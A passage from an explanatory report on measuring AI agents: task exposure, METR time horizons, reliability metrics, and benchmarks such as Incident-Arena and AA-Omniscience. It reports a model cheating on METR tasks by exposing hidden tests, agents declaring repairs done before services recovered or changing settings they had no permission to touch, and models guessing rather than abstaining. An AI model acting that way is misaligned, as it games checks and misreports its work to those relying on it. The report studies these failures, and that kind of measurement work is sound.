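Other models lead to similar conclusions from different assumptions. *Workflows and Automation* assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. For instance, a doctor who asks about a patient's symptoms may find the diagnosis easier. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a group adds little output compared with automating the rest.

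*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* adds that the order of tasks matters. If AI can do five of a job's ten steps, the job has an exposure of 50%, whichever five they are. If they are the first five, the AI can do them in one run and hand over the result once. If they are every second step, a person has to pick up the work five times, and checking it each time may take longer than doing the step.

### Reorganising the job

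These calculations assume the job stays as it is, but firms can change it. O\*NET's tasks describe work that people organised around other people. A lawyer supervises legal assistants because assistants do some of the work. If AI agents did that work instead, the supervision task might disappear, even if no AI could supervise assistants. Counting it as a task AI can't do would then make the job look harder to automate than it is.

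Firms can also divide the work by case. If AI does 90% of the work on every insurance claim, a person still has to handle every claim. If agents instead handle the routine 90% of claims from start to finish, people handle only the other 10%, and customers with routine claims don't have to wait for a person. The amount of human work might be about the same, but most of the bottlenecks are gone. This works only if the firm can tell in advance which claims are routine, or if agents reliably notice when a claim isn't.

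Reorganising can create work too. Somebody has to specify what the agents should do, check the results and answer for mistakes, and O\*NET may not list those tasks yet. For example, a forecast based on the old task list would have missed the extra code review in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

Radiology shows the risk of predicting jobs from tasks alone. In 2025 Narayanan knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, but radiology had adopted AI enthusiastically and was growing. Anyone who had counted radiologists' tasks and subtracted the ones AI could do would have expected the profession to shrink. The example is now more than a year old, and one profession's growth can't settle what will happen to others, such as legal secretaries. In his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out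 of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

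## Is the length of tasks a better measure?

A count of tasks gives a two-line repair the same weight as a week's project. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. The scale has no maximum, unlike a percentage, so one chart can cover both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, and the models of late 2026.

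### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. Five of them show the range:

| Task | Time a skilled person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
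| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trades about 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

METR first timed people doing the tasks. They were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks.

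AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, success meant reaching a level METR set based on human results.

Longer tasks have lower success rates, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI's index uses the same kind of curve, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans.

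Rearranging the equation gives the task length for any success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

According to the curve, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a $\beta$ of 1 has a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a forty-hour task. Its 80% horizon is two and a half hours. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be ten hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 38 minutes. In the original study, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

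### What a ten-hour horizon means

The hours in a time horizon measure how long the tasks take human testers, not how long the model runs. An agent might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes, but people often take a ten-hour horizon to mean that a model can work alone for ten hours. In January 2026 METR published a list of such misreadings, written by one of the study's lead authors, who describes the horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

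A company also can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than ten hours. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the model above, with $\beta$ at 1, the curve predicts that success rate on tasks of about 12 minutes. A "half-life" model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, would give a different figure. METR doesn't publish horizons for success rates that high because it has too few tasks to measure them. Doubling the horizon also won't halve the need for people, since an agent that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out.

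The horizon also depends on whose times are used. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of repairs to METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor ten hours would take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours. METR's testers were skilled but new to each task, so a horizon is a better guide to the work a firm might give to a freelancer than to the work of somebody who has been on the project for years.

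### From two seconds to 27 hours

The original study, first released in March 2025, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Part of the improvement came from agents getting stuck less often. GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts the researchers read, while OpenAI's o1 did so in 2 of 32. By extending the trend, the study projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

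By January 2026, METR's test suite was running short of tasks that were hard for the models. METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Model | Horizon on the first set of tasks | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
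| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The trend became steeper because the old models' horizons fell and the new models' rose. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time went from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024 it was 89 days, so the estimated pace depends a lot on the starting year.

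In the same month, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The measurements then became harder to make. In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. That month, METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same scaffold, for example by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating, and timing more people on the tasks could not settle how to do that.

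METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that on the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. This doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two figures from January, so on its own it isn't evidence of a further acceleration. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's January forecast, but the comparison is loose because the tasks have changed.

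### How firm the numbers are

The lengths of the longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. An analysis METR published in March 2026 suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. Errors this large can produce strange results. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) points out that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

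These errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length somebody has overestimated. METR guesses that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Leaving out failed human attempts probably biases the horizons the other way, making them too short. Of 558 human attempts at the original study's tasks of a minute or more, only 286 succeeded, and METR calculates a task's length from the successes alone. If a tester gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. METR defends leaving out the failures on the grounds that testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

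The same reanalysis, posted on November 29, found the pace of growth much more robust than the horizons. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon should also be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

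That argument fails if the error changes with the length of the task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Overestimating the length of long tasks would make growth look faster, and METR concedes in its January list that this could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. Even so, the horizon seems a good way to follow the pace of progress on software tasks, though at best a rough guide to any single model. METR takes much the same view, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

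A few tasks can also change a model's score. *How to game the METR plot* says that only 14 tasks, those in the range of one to four hours, decided the results of the leading models in 2025, and that a developer could train for them. When METR left out the tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation tasks, so the high scores may be genuine.

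According to the same critique, the steady exponential trend is almost built into the method, because with a logistic curve each extra task solved keeps the trend going. This seems too strong, since the curve makes the horizon rise when a model solves more long tasks but doesn't determine how many months pass between rises.

The fitted curve can produce odd results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its performance. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

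More tasks would help with much of this, but they are expensive. Thomas Kwa, replying to abstractapplic, said that METR had made the fewest tasks it could while keeping acceptable error bars, and had already spent over $150,000.

### Equal steps in hours

Unlike benchmark scores, the time horizon is on a ratio scale, but this is a scale of task length and not necessarily of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of length elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

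Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI has the same problem with units. METR's data can support the claim that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, but not the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every few months. Fithian's result doesn't make recent progress look less impressive, though. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, and their horizons have kept doubling quickly even though doubling is harder above that length.

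The past trend is also compatible with quite different futures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and finds that they match it equally well but give very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues' prediction of a one-month horizon assumes that the trend will continue. It also assumes that "a one-month task" will keep a clear meaning, which METR doubts. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but none of METR's tasks at the time of its January list included any interaction with a person. A "three-year horizon" could mean doing a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback or doing it alone, and the data don't show which.

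### Software and everything else

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, though the chart measures software tasks. METR's own results vary widely between kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer as a person does were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

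Defenders of the chart reply that horizons have grown similarly across many benchmarks. In a comment published by Transformer, the critic answers that those benchmarks share the same faults. People often guessed the task lengths, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If so, the agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, though it still counts against the idea that the trend comes from METR's choice of tasks.

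Length doesn't even predict difficulty in every set of software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although higher-paid jobs should usually take longer. METR's January list says its author still doesn't know why.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. At a given length, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved about as fast on them as on tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers performance more than it slows improvement, at least within METR's tasks. However, all of those tasks had automatic scoring, and real work is often much messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons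 on OpenAI's and Google's own work are far shorter than METR's.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade. METR acknowledges that, to avoid overstating real-world performance, it would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than those the AI companies build.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which tests machine-learning problems. For each, Epoch AI fitted several curves to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted the later data. The first three measures had clearly accelerated. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then progressed two to three times as fast as models without reasoning.

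Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that developers have been training for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

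### When no program can check the answer

METR has therefore added tasks that need judgment. Choosing a research direction is a typical example of such a task in AI research, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

METR's reviews of individual models show this contrast. One of its checkable tasks is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In September, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable work, largely because of strong results on this task and information from Anthropic. On an open-ended research task in the June review, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By September, METR was using a task called Sunlight, in which an agent researches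 an open question and writes a report.

The November update included two other judgment tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes from reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers, whose own work is designing such evaluations, scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

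Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating seems inconsistent with models producing no useful designs, unless the bar is a competent attempt and a useful design must be better than that. A pass rate that counted only useful designs would have stayed at zero and hidden the improvement.

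Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read each answer, which limits how many attempts METR can grade, and two experts may disagree about the same answer. Task length is also less helpful for these tasks, because a person can spend a week on a research idea and still end up with a bad one.

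## Why does a high average score not imply reliability?

Benchmark scores and time horizons both average over successes and failures, so two agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two agents both average 80% on a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A company using A can find out which 20 tasks to give to somebody else, but a company using B can't, because B may fail today at a task it did correctly yesterday.

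To tell the two apart, a tester has to run each task more than once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If task $i$ has a success probability of $p_i$ and the attempts are independent, then over $T$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i^k$$

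*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure called outcome consistency, which averages $(2p_i - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p_i$ is the agent's probability of success on task $i$. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on each task, and 0 if the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
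| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | almost 100% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

B is the better choice for work like the Navier–Stokes proof, where a computer can pick out the one attempt that succeeded, while A is better for work that has to go right every time. An agent that failed every task would also have an outcome consistency of 1, so outcome consistency is only useful alongside the average score.

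A and B are the two extremes, and real agents fall somewhere in between. For an agent with an average score of $a$, pass^k can't be higher than $a$ or lower than $a^k$, so an agent that averages 80% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt but only 25% of the time on all eight. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only about 2% of the time, so it must have nearly always solved a good number of the tasks.

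### How small errors compound

Success rates multiply across the steps of a single task just as they do across the linked tasks of a job. With 100 independent steps, a 99% success rate on each and no chance to fix mistakes, an agent finishes the task with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) turns this around and asks how many steps $n$ an agent can take while keeping a success rate of $q$. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step,

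$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\epsilon}.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has only an even chance of completing a 69-step task, so a high score on short tasks can hide a lot of unreliability on longer ones. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would add only 0.9 points to its score on a benchmark of single steps, but would give it an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, about ten times as long.

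### The half-life model

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into equal steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoids this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Like METR, he measures a task's length by the time a person would need, and he assumes that the agent runs the same risk of failure in each of those minutes. He found that this assumption fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve.

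Let $S(t)$ be the chance of completing a task of length $t$. If the risk never changes, a task of length $t+u$ is like a task of length $t$ followed by one of length $u$, so

$$S(t+u) = S(t)\,S(u).$$

Only an exponential curve, $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, has this property and falls steadily from 100%. Call the length at which the agent succeeds half the time $h$. Then $e^{-\lambda h} = \tfrac12$, which gives $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$ and

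$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent's chance of success falls with task length according to the same formula as radioactive decay, so its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

Solving for the length gives $t_p = h \log_2(1/p)$, the longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$. The table uses a half-life $h$ of 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reported for public models in November 2026.

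| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

The drop from 27 hours to 23 minutes is a factor of 69, or about six doublings. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, agents would reach 99% success on 27-hour tasks in a little under two years, so poor reliability would be a temporary problem and perhaps a fairly short one.

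### Is the failure rate really constant?

If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be a sixth to a quarter as long, which means that agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant rate would imply.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, which we can write as

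$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^c}.$$

This is the half-life model when $c$ is 1, and when $c$ is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $c$ for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. With $c$ at 0.6 and the same 27-hour horizon, an agent has a 35% chance of success on a 54-hour task, instead of the half-life model's 25%, but it has a 99% chance only on tasks of up to about 84 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls the horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

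We'd expect a falling failure rate if agents notice and repair their mistakes. That they do so is the usual reply to the arithmetic of compounding, and it is a strong one. If the agent with 100 steps and a 1% error rate caught and fixed half its errors, its chance of finishing would rise from 37% to 61%, and if it fixed nine in ten, to 90%. Agents have become better at this. In METR's original study, newer models were much less likely to keep repeating an action that didn't work.

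Repairs take time, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may reflect those failures rather than a demanding task. Some mistakes can't be undone. In the paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its own workspace.

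It is also doubtful that METR's data show agents recovering. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent's average success rate would be 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, as it would if the agent became more dependable later in a task, even though the failure rate within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule it out, however much data they include.

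Zhao's solution is to use repeated runs. With a constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. This holds even for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one, or even shorter if the failure rate falls during a task. In an analysis that Zhao cites, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

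Zhao's main estimates, which use pairs of runs, give no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and they suggest a rising rate for the five leading models in METR's older data. The evidence for a rising rate disappears in the newer data if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI. To settle the question, somebody would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

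*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of several kinds of task over 10,664 runs and compared how well three shapes of curve fitted the results. Steady proportional decline, which the half-life model predicts from a constant failure rate, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance dropped suddenly, and strong models were nearly perfect until the task reached a critical length. The half-life model therefore seems good enough for rough estimates near the 50% horizon, but it is not a sound basis for promising 99% success.

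### Twelve measures of reliability

When people call a worker or a machine reliable, they mean more than repeated success. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, studied how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. They settled on four dimensions of reliability and gave each two to four measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
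|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Results of repeated runs of a task |
| | Types of action | How often each run uses each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail and normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy after data formats change and normal accuracy |
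| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions and normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and confidence in failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

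Discrimination means that an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent can be calibrated without this property. For example, one that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which tasks to check.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles an airline's bookings and refunds for simulated customers. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

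Each agent did every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used another language model to look for broken rules.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The details are more mixed:

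- **Clear improvement.** Recent models were better calibrated, especially the Claude models, and the newest broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
- **Little room to improve.** Most models already coped well with failing tools and changed data formats.
- **Modest improvement.** Rewording the instructions still lowered the accuracy of many models, though somewhat less for the latest ones.
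- **Little improvement.** Outcome consistency stayed low. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of tokens and computation varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem, so its runs differ more. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but this advantage was smaller than their advantage in accuracy.

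The headline comparison between overall reliability and accuracy has a weakness, because the two scores have different units. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and it had less room to rise because two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum. The finding about consistency doesn't depend on this average, so it is more convincing.

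The researchers leave safety out of the overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}.$$

An agent that caused the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99, so even a separate score should be read alongside the individual cases.

The researchers tested agents on only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and used one scaffold for each. On τ-bench, each model had only 130 ordinary runs, five on each of 26 tasks. Running each task only five times also makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B from the opening example has a true outcome consistency of 0.36, but would score about 0.49 on average in a five-run test, because it would often succeed five times in a row by luck. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5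 and Claude Opus 4.7, are several months older than the newest models of December 2026.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Greater capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, where an agent is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time and always be right. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in the way A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, but they say that current models are far from it and that developers keep moving to harder benchmarks as models improve.

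The average score limits how high or low pass^k can be. At an average of 99%, pass^5 must be between 95% and 99%, so an agent like A and one like B barely differ. But for a report that has to be right on 100 days in a row, the range is 37% to 99%. The objection is therefore strong for jobs that agents do a few times at very high accuracy, and much weaker for long or endlessly repeated ones.

How much reliability an agent needs also depends on the task and on whether a person checks the work. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their inconsistency, because a person usually reviews the code before anyone uses it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but a poor choice for approving refunds without review. For some work, such as brainstorming, an agent that gave the same answer every time would be less useful than one that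 varied its answers.

### Incident-Arena

An agent can repair its mistakes only if it can tell that something is still wrong. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with 20 tasks. In each task, an agent has an hour to fix a broken online service, such as a workplace chat application or a web shop. The service is a real running system, and simulated users keep sending it requests.

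The agent passes only if the service performs normally under continued traffic after the agent stops. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, without losing protected data or changing settings the agent had no permission to touch. An agent that simply deleted a backlog of requests to stop an alarm would fail.

The benchmark covers ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level, or 3,000 runs in total. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best result, about 65%, at its second-highest setting. Across all models and settings, agents passed 35% of the time.

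The agent often failed even after finding the fault. In half the runs, it took its first correct action within about three minutes. In 55% of the runs with usable records, it carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. About half of those that didn't pass failed because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while damaged records were still causing errors. In nearly all the other failures, the agent broke a safety condition, often by then changing a setting that had been fine.

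The problem is clearest in partial repairs. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 runs. They reported that the job was done in 549 of these runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

More reasoning didn't help much. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The average cost rose 2.3-fold.

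Agents that stopped within two minutes of a complete repair passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more to stop passed 19% of the time. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test the repair under load and then leave it alone. The advice sounds right, but the figures don't prove it, since an agent might carry on because it can see that the service is still failing. Fu and colleagues also compared runs within each task, which rules out the explanation that harder tasks take longer, but not this one.

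The confidence intervals are wide because each setting was run only three times, and 13 of the 20 tasks use the same chat application. The best model's 65% is an average over single attempts, so its pass^3, the rate at which all three attempts at a task succeed, could be much lower.

### Guessing

Factual questions offer a simpler test of whether a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, a guess can gain a point but never lose one, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer.

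Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent benchmarking firm, measures knowledge and guessing separately. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

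This is the share of the questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway. It isn't the share of all its answers that are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, in which each correct answer counts for a point and each incorrect one costs a point. From these figures we can work out roughly what two leading models would do with 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or no answer |
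|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 680 | 220 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 585 | 45 | 370 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the firm's published list, 68%, but it guessed on about 69% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and had the best net score, although it got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, 4%.

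The rate of guessing can change much more than knowledge from one model to the next. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra was only modestly more accurate. A low rate isn't enough to show that a model is reliable, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The test also measures what a model can recall, and an agent with a search engine could look up many of the answers if it recognised that it needed to.

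## What happens when AI is given whole pieces of real work?

The most direct way to find out whether AI can do a piece of work is to give it the whole job and see whether whoever receives the result accepts it. The work is end-to-end, meaning that nobody does any of the steps for the AI in advance. Such tests are slow and expensive, so there are few of them.

### Paid freelance projects

The broadest is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. It has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, they came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000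 in total, which averages $600 per project.

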